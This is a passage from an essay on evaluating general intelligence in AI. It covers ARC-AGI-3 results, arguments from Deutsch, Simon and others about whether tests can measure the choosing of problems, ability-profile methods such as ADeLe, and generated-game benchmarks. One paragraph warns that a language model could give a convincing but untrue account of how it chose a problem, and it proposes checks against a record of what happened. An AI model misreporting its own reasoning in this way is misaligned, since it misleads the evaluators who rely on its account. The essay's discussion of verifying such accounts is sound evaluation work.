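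In the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of LS20 in several formats. With the numbers alone, it took 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24. Adding a description of the layout reduced this to 12, and letting the model write search programs reduced it to 6, compared with about 10 for people. Each format was tried only once, so the results show that format can matter a great deal but give little idea of how much it usually matters.

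On a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in only 6 actions when it also had a briefing. The study infers that the model could plan all along. That seems right, but the briefing explained what the objects did and how they depended on each other, which players are supposed to discover for themselves. The trial therefore cannot show whether the model had failed to see the shapes or failed to work out what they were for.

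The study's own agent, Sarbloh, lost 40.6 points out of 100 in its main run on the public games. Of these, 29.3 points, or 72%, came from levels it did not finish or never reached. The study attributes those losses to faulty perception, based on the agent's records. On levels where it got stuck, the agent restated its goal a median of eight times, compared with once on levels it cleared. In one game, it declared the task impossible after 739 actions and then took another 1,240. But an agent that saw every shape correctly could also behave this way if it had the wrong idea of the goal.

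Sarbloh includes a program that describes each picture to the model. The program reconstructed the grid perfectly in all 23 games that were not used to design it, but it identified the object under the player's control in only 6 of 14 games that used keys. A single picture often doesn't show which object that is, so the player has to press a key and see what moves. With these descriptions turned on for the public games, the score was 63.5%, compared with 59.4% in the main run without them. The gain is small for something that supposedly governs performance, although each figure comes from a single run.

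OpenAI's experiment is also evidence against poor perception as the main explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol received the pictures as text in both conditions, and better memory alone nearly tripled its score. The foundation took Opus 4.6's 97.1% on TR87 as evidence that the format was not the limiting factor. Poor perception probably explains some failures, especially in weaker models, but forgetting and wrong guesses about the goal explain others.

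### What the designers still decide

ARC-AGI-3 withholds the goal as well as the items and the rules. The foundation calls this part of the test "goal-setting" and says the player chooses a target partly from "intrinsic drive". But the designers set one winning condition for each level. Zeng and colleagues formalise this condition as a function that equals 1 when the player has won, and treat it as another hidden fact for the agent to infer. In LS20, for example, a player who pursued a goal other than matching symbols would score nothing for it.

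Players also get some help in finding the goal. The foundation's launch prompt told models they were playing a game and their goal was to win. The display shows players which level they have reached, so they know at once when they have done something right. The tutorial is easy enough that many players get this first confirmation quickly.

The representation is also fixed. A player has to work out which shapes matter, but the grid is always of the same kind, and the player can respond only with the controls the designers provide, of which there are at most seven.

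The designers also choose the problems, and the foundation plans a different kind of task for ARC-AGI-4. A few participants in the human tests made their own choice, abandoning the difficult games and hurrying through as many easy ones as they could, apparently to collect more of the $5 bonuses. The foundation decided they had misunderstood the incentives and excluded their sessions from the analysis.

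## Whether a test can measure the choosing and framing of problems

People chose every game in ARC-AGI-3, as well as the problems behind AI's best-known results in science. For example, the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger gave an internal OpenAI model a problem that concerted efforts had failed to solve, and that he was not sure he could solve himself without unlimited time. The model quickly reasoned through it. But the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that Strominger had picked the problem carefully, and that physicists had to understand it well enough to pose it clearly to the model.

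A critic can give the model full credit for the solution and still say that Strominger did an essential part of the work. Applied to tests, the criticism is:

1. General intelligence includes deciding which problem deserves attention and how to describe it.
2. A test has to give the test-taker a problem.
3. Whoever writes the test has therefore already made that decision.
4. So no score can show whether the test-taker could have made it.

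A test that supplies the problems does not measure whether a system can choose its own. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint that builders can prepare a system for a known test. Keeping the problems secret and varied does not help, because the test still supplies them. A system that cannot choose problems would be as likely to pass as one that can, so a pass is not evidence of that ability.

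Critics may draw any of three conclusions from this, and each needs its own defence:

- Present tests leave out the choice of problem.
- Any test fixed in advance must leave it out.
- No evidence of any kind could show that a machine chooses problems well.

### What present tests leave out

The claim that present tests don't measure the choice of problems is nearly right. Even a test well protected against contamination can leave that choice out completely. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague built from other physicists' unpublished findings. Each problem would take a leading physicist about a day, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. But the contributors had already noticed each question, thought it worth a day's work and found that it had an answer.

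The same division of labour holds outside tests. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) covers ten days in November when AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among other results. It concludes that human researchers "still set the agenda", supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. This is a journalist's summary of who chose the problems, not evidence that the systems would have chosen badly if allowed to.

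Tests leave some choices to the test-taker, but not the choice of the main problem. A system proving a long theorem has to decide which smaller results to prove along the way, and a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to decide which shape to investigate.

### Deutsch's argument

In *Creative Blocks* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argues that what distinguishes human brains "cannot be specified" in the way that the other attributes of computer programs can. He compares two programs. One converts temperatures between scales, and a customer could in principle write down the right output for every input. The other has to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from its gravity. A customer who lists the acceptable explanations must already have invented them, so none of them will be new.

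A shortened version of the essay, from the Oxford Martin School (2012), gives the positive side of the view. People create explanations by conjecture and criticism, and a program that cannot violate predetermined constraints lacks creativity, which Deutsch considers the defining attribute of a person. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, extends this from explanations to goals. Together the essays contain this argument:

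1. Thinking means creating new explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses.
2. A thinker's objectives are ideas too, which the thinker creates and revises along the way.
3. A test compares what the test-taker does with a criterion that somebody fixed beforehand.
4. Nobody can write a criterion for an idea that nobody has had.
5. So an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", and no such test can identify one.

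Deutsch adds that researchers who want to create an AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

Step 4 is wrong to equate describing an answer with describing how to recognise one. Deutsch asks for an explanation of dark matter good enough for an academic journal, and a referee can apply that standard to a theory nobody has seen before. In mathematics, a proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, without needing an existing proof for comparison. Software could therefore verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human had written.

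Deutsch would reply, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that explanations, unlike proofs, have no criterion of truth. That is reasonable, and referees do reject good papers, but a fallible standard can still provide evidence. Popper's own account of how knowledge grows relies on criticism that may be mistaken.

Step 2 is more of a problem for evaluators. Deutsch points out that an AGI could learn to win at chess, but could also decide mid-game to aim for the most interesting position, or invent a new game, or refuse to play. Any of these decisions would give it a poor tournament result, so a low score may reflect a choice rather than an inability. The ARC-AGI-3 testers who skipped difficult games to collect bonuses made such a choice.

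### An examination in disobedience

Deutsch illustrates the point about goals by jokingly imagining Disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term. A pupil who disobeyed because the syllabus required it would be obeying. The passage comes from the 2019 chapter, though Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* presented it as a new essay in 2021.

The paradox arises only if those taking the test know about it. A teacher who wants to know which pupils think for themselves can tell the class, in an ordinary arithmetic lesson, to copy down a sum that is plainly wrong. Pupils who object are not doing so for marks, because they don't know they are being marked. But the teacher has still decided in advance what to look for.

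This works best the first time. Once pupils learn that objecting earns credit, they will start objecting to correct sums too, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Deutsch's paradox is therefore a serious problem for a published benchmark that developers train on, but a much smaller one for an observation that the test-taker doesn't expect.

Disobedience alone would be a poor sign of intelligence, since a broken printer also ignores instructions. When a pupil disobeys, a teacher has to find out whether the pupil had a good reason. An evaluator has to do the same when a machine drops one problem and takes up another.

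### What Altman proposed and what Deutsch answered

At a public conversation on 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described to Deutsch a hypothetical future model, GPT-8, that had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* quotes him as saying the model could "tell you its story of how it did it", including the problems it was thinking about and "why it decided to work on that". Altman added that it would still look like the output of a language model, but that it really would have solved the problem.

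Asked whether that would make it an AGI, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch, who asks how we know that people are general intelligences and answers, "By telling their story." He says human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", not mechanically turning motivations into actions or prompts into output. He compares this with science, which he says starts with seeing a problem, not with extracting theories from data.

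Deutsch could accept what Altman described without giving up his earlier position, although Windows Central took him to have accepted a definitive test. Altman described a discovery and a history for people to judge, with no scoring rule. Deutsch had already written in 2019 that he expected "we'll know an AGI when we see one". He therefore rejects the view that no evidence could ever be enough to identify an AGI, and critics who hold it cannot cite him in support.

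Altman's case would not test the choice of problem if OpenAI had told GPT-8 to solve quantum gravity, because the model's real reason for working on it would be that somebody asked. The discovery would be extraordinary, but it would not show whether the model could have found the problem itself. Windows Central raises a separate objection, that solving a problem in physics would not show mastery of a wide range of subjects.

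There is reason to trust a language model's account of how it chose a problem less than a scientist's, because its training data contains many such accounts by scientists and it could produce a convincing one whether or not it was true. An evaluator would have to check the account against a record of what people asked the model to do, what else it considered and what it abandoned. The evaluator can also run the model again with the stated reason removed. For example, if the stated reason was that two experiments disagreed, the evaluator can supply results that agree and see whether the model makes the same choice and gives the same explanation.

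Nobody has met Altman's condition yet. On 25 November 2026 a Stanford physicist published a paper that claimed to quantise gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements, and Altman shared it. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) replied that the paper "doesn't even come close". It turns the variables of the classical theory into quantum ones, an approach whose original version stalled in the 1980s. In Oppenheim's view, the paper solves none of the big problems from that time, sidesteps a few, and assumes away or omits the rest. Evidently, judging afterwards whether an attempt has succeeded also takes expert work.

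### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that no AGI can come from algorithms as AI researchers now use them. They are more pessimistic than Deutsch, who thinks an AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman base their argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses depend on what the agent wants and what else is available. They argue that nobody can list all these uses in advance, and that an algorithm can work only with possibilities that somebody has defined for it. Organisms, they argue, escape this limit because having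 to keep themselves alive gives them goals of their own and a reason to notice new uses for things.

The premise about screwdrivers is convincing, but the one about algorithms does not follow from it. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, yet a program with a finite vocabulary can write a new one, including one that describes a new use for a screwdriver. The programmer only has to supply the means of describing possibilities. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that a truly new use may need a concept that the vocabulary lacks. But people face the same difficulty, and usually deal with it by combining old concepts or experimenting until they have something to name.

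Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blogger's response to Deutsch, contains a similar objection to his claim about emulation. The objection is that virtually anything can be a vehicle, so no description of where the atoms are could define all possible vehicles. This seems true, but a computer that emulated a brain would not need such a definition. If the brain could see that a tea tray would work as a sledge on a snowy hill, a faithful emulation could too.

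The argument is stronger as a criticism of tests than as a claim about machines. ARC-AGI-3 gives a player at most seven controls, which leaves no way to show an ability to find unlisted uses. To test this ability, an evaluator would have to let the system write and run its own programs, buy materials or ask people questions.

### Intelligence before there are goals

In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2017), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas object to how researchers define intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, starts with an agent, a separate environment and a reward to pursue. Weinbaum and Veitas think this leaves out the process that produces an agent with goals. They call that process open-ended intelligence and model it on cognitive development.

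On one view, a test that begins with an agent and a goal misses the most interesting part of intelligence, which is how the agent came to have goals. A newborn baby, for example, has needs, but it has not yet learned to tell objects, people and itself apart, and it has no list of problems to solve. It comes to care about particular things over several years, and only then does it make sense to ask how well it achieves its aims.

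This is a fair criticism of the definitions, and it also applies to Chollet's, since his formalism takes the system and the scoring function as given. But Weinbaum and Veitas are explaining how agents come to exist, whereas an evaluator usually has a finished system and wants to know what it can do, which doesn't require knowing how the system came to have its goals.

Their account still allows intelligence to be observed. Psychologists study how babies develop by watching what they look at and reach for, without first assigning them a goal. Researchers could likewise leave an AI system running for months and record what it returned to without instructions, though they would need to find out whether its training had taught it to do so.

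### Simon and the architect

Roitblat used Herbert Simon's idea of a well-structured problem to argue that people do the hard part of AI's work. Simon drew nearly the opposite lesson in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), where he argued that problems are hardly ever well structured to begin with, and that problem-solvers spend much of their effort creating the structure.

One of his examples is an architect designing a house:

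1. The client's wishes are vague, and nobody could list all the possible houses or say exactly what would make one acceptable.
2. The architect uses memory and experience to settle on a rough plan and divide it into parts.
3. Each part, such as the heating, is definite enough for ordinary methods.
4. Work on one part brings up new requirements, and the architect goes back and revises the others.

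At any moment an architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, even though the commission as a whole is not well structured. Simon saw no need for a special ability to frame problems, because he thought remembering, searching and checking were enough and a machine could do all three.

The owner of the failing shop might proceed in the same way. Vaguely worried about money, the owner asks when sales began to fall and finds that the date matches a change in the bus route. After spending a morning counting passers-by on each street, the owner thinks of moving the entrance. Nobody assigned the problem of where the door should be, and the owner found it by working through several smaller problems.

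If Simon is right, a test of problem-solving also tests some of the abilities needed to frame problems. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system chooses problems well, and that a good chooser would pass a certain difficult test 80% of the time and a bad one 60%. A pass then raises the probability that the system chooses well from 50% to 57%. A pass is therefore weak evidence of good choosing, though the criticism implied it would be no evidence at all.

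Scott, a reader of Conscious Entities, took Simon's side without naming him. He argued that engineers could combine many special-purpose solvers and add another, a "problem recognizer", to decide which of them to use in a given situation. If the recognizer could make mistakes and keep any that happened to work, the system would gradually extend its range. Scott doubted that anyone could tell the result from general intelligence.

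The blogger had argued that no algorithm could recognise things in this way, because applying a rule requires first recognising what it applies to, which would take another rule, and so on without end. Another reader answered that the process can stop at something hardwired in the brain, and the blogger agreed that it probably stops in "some sort of neural network structure". If so, there is no obvious reason why an artificial network couldn't do the same.

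Simon's account is less complete about the source of the architect's commission, which comes from a client. Deutsch agrees with Simon that the pursuit of understanding is a search through a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively, and denies only that the search has a predetermined objective. Simon could reply that an architect decides whether to take a commission by considering money, interest and time, which is also ordinary problem-solving. But this leaves open why the architect cares about those things, and the answer will eventually be upbringing or biology.

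### Fixing the standard and leaving the problem open

An evaluator can fix the resources, the time and the standard of success in advance and let the test-taker choose the problem. A test fixed in advance must leave out problem choice only if fixing a test is defined as fixing the problem.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind, according to Fortune (2023). An AI system receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by devising an original product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. Nobody tells the system what to make, so it has to notice something that people lack and would pay for, which is a large part of the shopkeeper's job.

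Suleyman's test would be noisy. A system could succeed by luck or with a thinly disguised copy of an existing product, so an evaluator would want several runs and a close look at each product. The test also sets the ultimate goal, so it tests only how a system chooses problems within that goal. For example, a system would fail if it decided that the $100,000 would do more good in a hospital.

An evaluator could leave the task more open by giving the system a town's health records, a budget and six months, and asking it to find something worth doing. Experts would decide in advance how to judge the choices, but would not specify a problem. They would then compare the system's choice with those of people who had the same records, without knowing which was the system's.

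A test can instruct a system to choose a problem and still measure how well it chooses. A supervisor may likewise tell a doctoral student to find a topic. If the student returns with a question that nobody in the department had thought of and that turns out to matter, the student gets credit for the question, even though the search began with an instruction.

Part of Deutsch's argument still holds. Any standard that people write in advance will miss some good choices, especially those that show the standard is mistaken. A low score on a test that uses such a standard is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot choose well. But the test can detect other good choices, just as a medical test may be useful even though it misses some patients with the disease.

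### The evidence we accept from people

Nobody specified general relativity before Einstein produced it, yet physicists readily recognised it as original. People often judge each other's originality from what somebody made and how they came to make it. If this evidence counts for people, anyone who says it could never count for a machine has to explain why machines are different.

We may credit other people with choosing their own problems because they are built like us. Each of us knows that we sometimes do this, and other people have similar brains and childhoods, so they probably do it too. That is a reasonable basis for starting with a higher probability for a person than for a machine, but the machine's behaviour is still evidence. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance that a machine chooses its own problems should raise that estimate after observing behaviour that is much more likely from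 a system that chooses than from one that doesn't.

Another explanation is that a machine's goals come from its makers. Marginal Revolution raises the possibility that we enslave AIs no more than nature has enslaved us to drives for sex and status. Human beings did not choose those drives. Deutsch would say that people can criticise and act against them, as monks and hunger strikers do. But that difference lies in what people do with the goals they were given, and an observer could look for the same criticism or resistance in a machine.

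So some evidence could bear on the question. But relying only on our ability to recognize an AGI is risky. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold for the evidence. People who expect to know an AGI when they see one can at least write down beforehand what record of a system's choices would persuade them, without specifying the choices themselves.

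## Ability profiles and newly made tasks

People deciding whether to use an AI system usually want a score that predicts how well it will handle unfamiliar tasks. To predict this, some researchers try to infer the system's abilities from its results on many different tasks. Others make new tasks for each test, so that neither the system nor its builders can prepare.

### Tasks and abilities

An ordinary benchmark measures how well a system performs a task. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, calls this task-oriented evaluation and contrasts it with ability-oriented evaluation, which describes a system by its cognitive abilities. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Evaluation*, defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to do well in a range of information-processing tasks. A task may require several abilities at once. Driving, for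 example, requires spatial ability but also other abilities.

Hernández-Orallo recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones, such as a household assistant whose owner will ask it to do tasks its makers never specified.

Adding tasks to a benchmark does not turn it into a measure of ability. *AI Evaluation* describes a robot that looks at a table, recognises either a chessboard or a game of bridge, and switches to the matching program. Its builders could raise its average score across games by adding programs for a hundred more, but it still couldn't play a game it had no program for.

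A test named after an ability can also miss part of it. The programs entered in AI planning competitions only plan, and researchers decide for them that a problem calls for planning, so the programs never have to recognize this themselves.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, turned the ability-oriented approach into a working method. Hernández-Orallo is one of the group. The method has four steps:

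1. Write a rubric for each of 18 demands that a question can make, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and examples of every level.
2. Have a language model rate every question on all 18.
3. Give the questions to the system under test, and find out how its success rate falls as each demand rises.
4. Rate a new question in the same way, and predict whether the system will answer it correctly.

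Eleven of the demands are cognitive, such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Another five cover knowledge of broad fields such as the natural sciences. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might be rated 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

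The remaining two demands are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, and it helps to show when a model may be succeeding from memory. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the task. If an examiner sets ten easy sums and gives credit only when all ten are right, more people will fail than with one sum, but the test requires no more skill at arithmetic. Without a separate rating for volume, an evaluator might conclude that those who failed were bad at arithmetic.

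Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with these agreed levels.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers fit a curve of roughly this form:

P(success at level d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − b))).

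Here b is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply its success rate falls as the level rises. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. If k were 1, it would succeed on 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5. The researchers fitted this curve only to the 3,785 questions on which no other demand had a higher rating, so that a failure was less likely to come from another demand.

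The model got 62% of those questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the average would drop below 40%. The success rate at each level would not change, and the ability would still be 4.3. An average depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, which is one reason percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

The ratings also help show whether a test measures what it is meant to measure (its construct validity). A civil service examination intended to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to show much about the limits of a model's ability.

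### How well the profiles predict

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, from the small Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor of success on the demand ratings and a measure of how hard each question's answer was to guess. They compared these predictors with a version of Llama trained to predict success from the text of the question.

They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted success rate and the actual one. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

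| What was new to the predictor | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, trained Llama | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 3.7 points | 12.1 points |

Predictions based on the demand ratings are clearly better calibrated. Training the simple predictor for one model also took only four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version. The demand ratings have a smaller advantage in telling successes from failures. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the two methods scored almost the same on new benchmarks, at 0.71 and 0.70.

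Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, reports in its summary *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate at predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This probably refers to the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on individual questions, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. When whole benchmarks were left out of the predictor's training data, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

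*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), it resolves the long debate about whether AI can reason, because the two sides had used tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. This difference explains many of the conflicting results. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. But some critics say that models use shortcuts to get even the easy questions right, and plotting success against difficulty cannot rule this out.

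More basically, the predictions are limited evidence of adaptability because the benchmarks in the last row of the table were new to the predictor, but the models may have seen similar questions in training. The atypicality rating only partly addresses this problem, since it is GPT-4o's estimate of how common a question is, not a record of any model's training data.

The scales also need more levels for hard questions. The o1 model already got 84% of the questions right, and current models are far stronger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had very few good questions at level 5 and above, and propose a second rubric that would divide those questions into levels 5 to 10. They would keep the old levels so that results for old and new models stay comparable.

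### Comparing the profile with people

No level on these scales counts as general intelligence. Two other frameworks supply a standard by comparing AI with human beings.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which grew partly out of Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

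One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains suited to a digital system, such as reasoning, knowledge, memory, vision and speed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches their reasoning domain to fluid intelligence and their knowledge domain to crystallised intelligence. Each domain counts for a tenth of the "AGI Score", and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored roughly 27% and GPT-5 roughly 57%.

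*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits this definition with specifying exactly which people it uses for comparison and drawing on a century of work on mental tests. The paper describes the results as "jagged", with high proficiency in knowledge and serious deficits elsewhere, most prominently in storing long-term memories. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system has to do these things unprompted or only when asked.

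A system that was perfect in nine domains but could store no new memories would still get a total of 90%, although a person in that condition would struggle to keep most jobs. The total also does not show that one general ability lies behind the ten results, because adding up the domain scores does not test whether they correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the psychological research on it.

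Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and report where the system falls in the range of human results. This produces a profile instead of a single total, which avoids the problem with totals. The framework is mainly a plan for tests. Many of them did not exist when DeepMind published it, and the company ran a competition for people to design some. Learning, one of the ten faculties, comes closest to what Chollet wants to measure.

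### Do human abilities fit machines?

The main objection to these frameworks is that psychologists found their categories by studying people. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo warns that two quite different capacities may be classed as one human ability only because they occur together in our species. Similar capacities may be classed as two abilities because they depend on different genes or parts of the brain.

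People with large vocabularies tend to reason well, perhaps because they work out the meanings of new words from context, so a vocabulary test gives some evidence of how well a person reasons. It gives much weaker evidence about a language model, which has read a definition of nearly every word.

A program can do about as well as an ordinary person on IQ tests without the many other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. According to *AI Evaluation*, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program in 2003, in fewer than 1,000 lines, that averaged 96 on a dozen tests. It could only answer particular kinds of IQ question, and they said plainly that it was not intelligent.

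The objection applies most strongly to Hendrycks and colleagues, who adopted a theory of human abilities and weighted each domain equally. It applies less to Zhou and colleagues, who dropped human categories that reveal little about AI, such as processing speed, and also drew on research into animals and machines. They also rate the questions instead of inferring abilities from correlations between systems' scores. Such correlations are unstable in AI because new models keep changing the population of systems. Two studies that used them, only months apart, found different sets of abilities in language models.

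A demand scale that predicts results can also be useful even if it matches nothing inside the machine. An AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks is decent evidence that these scales capture something, but it is far enough from perfect that machines' performance may also depend on demands no human psychologist would have thought of.

### Games that nobody has prepared for

The other approach shows developers less of the test, since they will prepare for whatever they can see. In "sandbox" evaluation, as Hernández-Orallo describes it, developers receive an environment in which to train their system, and evaluators disclose the tasks only after training ends. The Animal-AI Olympics did this with problems adapted from research on animal cognition.

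General game playing competitions, which began in 2005, go further by changing the game. Each program receives the rules when play starts and must play without human help. But the organisers chose the games by hand from a particular family, and *AI Evaluation* judged that many programs that played them well would be helpless at simple video games.

A language model can now produce the games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) introduced gg-bench, which works as follows:

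1. A language model invents a two-player game and describes it in words.
2. The model writes the game as a program.
3. A separate learning program practises by playing the game against itself.
4. The model under test reads the description, sees the board and a list of legal moves, and plays against the practised program.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7% to 9% of their games. Models that reasoned at length before moving, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won 31% to 36%. Current models are much stronger, so these figures mainly show that the test could distinguish between the models of early 2025.

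In gg-bench, the model plays without practice against an opponent that has practised the game, so a loss does not show that a human beginner would have done better. The model is also told the rules and the goal, which a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover. gg-bench therefore tests how well a model can work out good play in an unfamiliar game once the game has been explained. Its great advantage is that evaluators can generate more games whenever the old ones leak. But a language model generates all of them, so they may be less novel to another model trained on similar text.

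In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), Ying and colleagues propose testing AI systems on games whose hidden structure is new to the player. The tests would measure how quickly a system builds a world model, an internal picture of how its surroundings work, and how well it revises that picture when something unexpected happens. The paper reports no scores.

Its 2026 successor, *AI GameStore*, uses games that people made for other people. The reasoning is that human games together exercise most human abilities, because people invent games that they can learn and will enjoy. A language model, with human help, adapted 100 games from the popularity charts of Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. Seven leading models that could process images then played short sessions. On most games, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. They had particular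 trouble with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game world worked.

This comparison with people is more informative than a win rate against a program, because it shows that ordinary players can cope with the same games in the same time. The comparison is still uneven, since people have practice from other phone games and models have trained on text about popular ones. The scores are also from early 2026, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast later that year that these results are probably a poor guide to what models can do now.

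### Ten unknown worlds

Pfister and Jud, who argued that ARC puzzles all share one structure, propose a test with far more variety. A system would have to reach goals in ten different worlds with no prior knowledge of them. In one, it might control a robot on a simulated Mars and build a habitat for astronauts. In another, it would inhabit an alien body on a gas planet, in a universe with four spatial dimensions, and have to produce a certain chemical element. In others, it might play a strategy game against people, or have no body and predict what will happen next.

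No system would enter the same world twice, and each system's score would depend on how fully and efficiently it reached the goals. Evaluators could start with simple worlds and make them harder as systems improved. Pfister and Jud reject Chollet's view that the tasks should suit humans. In a universe with different laws, built-in human assumptions about objects or causes would be a handicap, so builders would have to focus on intelligence itself.

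Some of the suggested tasks do not fit this aim. A model that has read a great deal about Mars, construction and strategy games starts with a lot of relevant knowledge. So does a model that has to predict a new product's sales from market data, another suggested task. Only the more alien worlds remove that advantage, but they lack a human baseline, since few people could do anything useful in four dimensions.

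Pfister and Jud acknowledge that generated worlds would resemble one another, because a human has to think of each one, it has to be possible to describe it formally, and a present-day computer has to be able to run it. They concede that, with enough training, a system could acquire a skill tailored to such worlds and succeed to a limited extent without much intelligence. They suggest taking training time into account and requiring systems to be compact, which would make such a skill harder, but not impossible, to acquire.

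The worlds in the test will inevitably be somewhat alike, because under the proposal's own reply to the No Free Lunch theorems, each must have regularities. This is a problem when the likeness comes from the tools used to generate the worlds. If the same physics software runs all ten, a system may learn the quirks of that software. To check for this, an evaluator could have a second team build more worlds with different tools. A large drop in the score on those worlds would suggest that the system had learned the quirks of the original tools.

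Nobody has had to answer these questions in practice, because the test is still an outline. It would also let the evaluator choose the goals. Pfister and Jud allow any goal as long as someone can measure how far the system has achieved it.

### Replacing the test whenever AI passes it

ARC Prize no longer looks for one test that will last. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that good benchmarks come from teams that study the technology, find the flaws in their tests and build new ones year after year. The aim is to keep finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until none are left. Chollet proposed in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when making such tasks becomes "simply impossible".

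Chollet answers the charge of moving the goalposts better than most critics of AI do, because he does not claim that passing any one version of his ARC benchmark proves general intelligence, and he says in advance what would. Hernández-Orallo similarly argued that if an AI system fails only on examples that people also fail on, the system may really be better.

A team that searches for AI's weak points will, by design, find unrepresentative tasks. Suppose AI matches people on 99 out of 100 kinds of simple task. The next benchmark will consist of the hundredth, and the first scores on it will be close to zero. Those scores show that a gap exists, but they don't measure how much of human ability it covers. *AI Evaluation* anticipated this problem with IQ tests, whose makers might be tempted to pick the most "machine-unfriendly" ones and refine the selection every time a machine passed, much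 as websites keep changing the puzzles they use to block bots.

### Is the length of the search a measurement?

AI systems have reached high scores on each successive version of ARC-AGI sooner after its release. OpenAI's o3 passed the first version after about 61 months. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the second by February 2026, 11 months after that version's release. GPT-6 Astra passed the third after six months, using its maker's own memory features.

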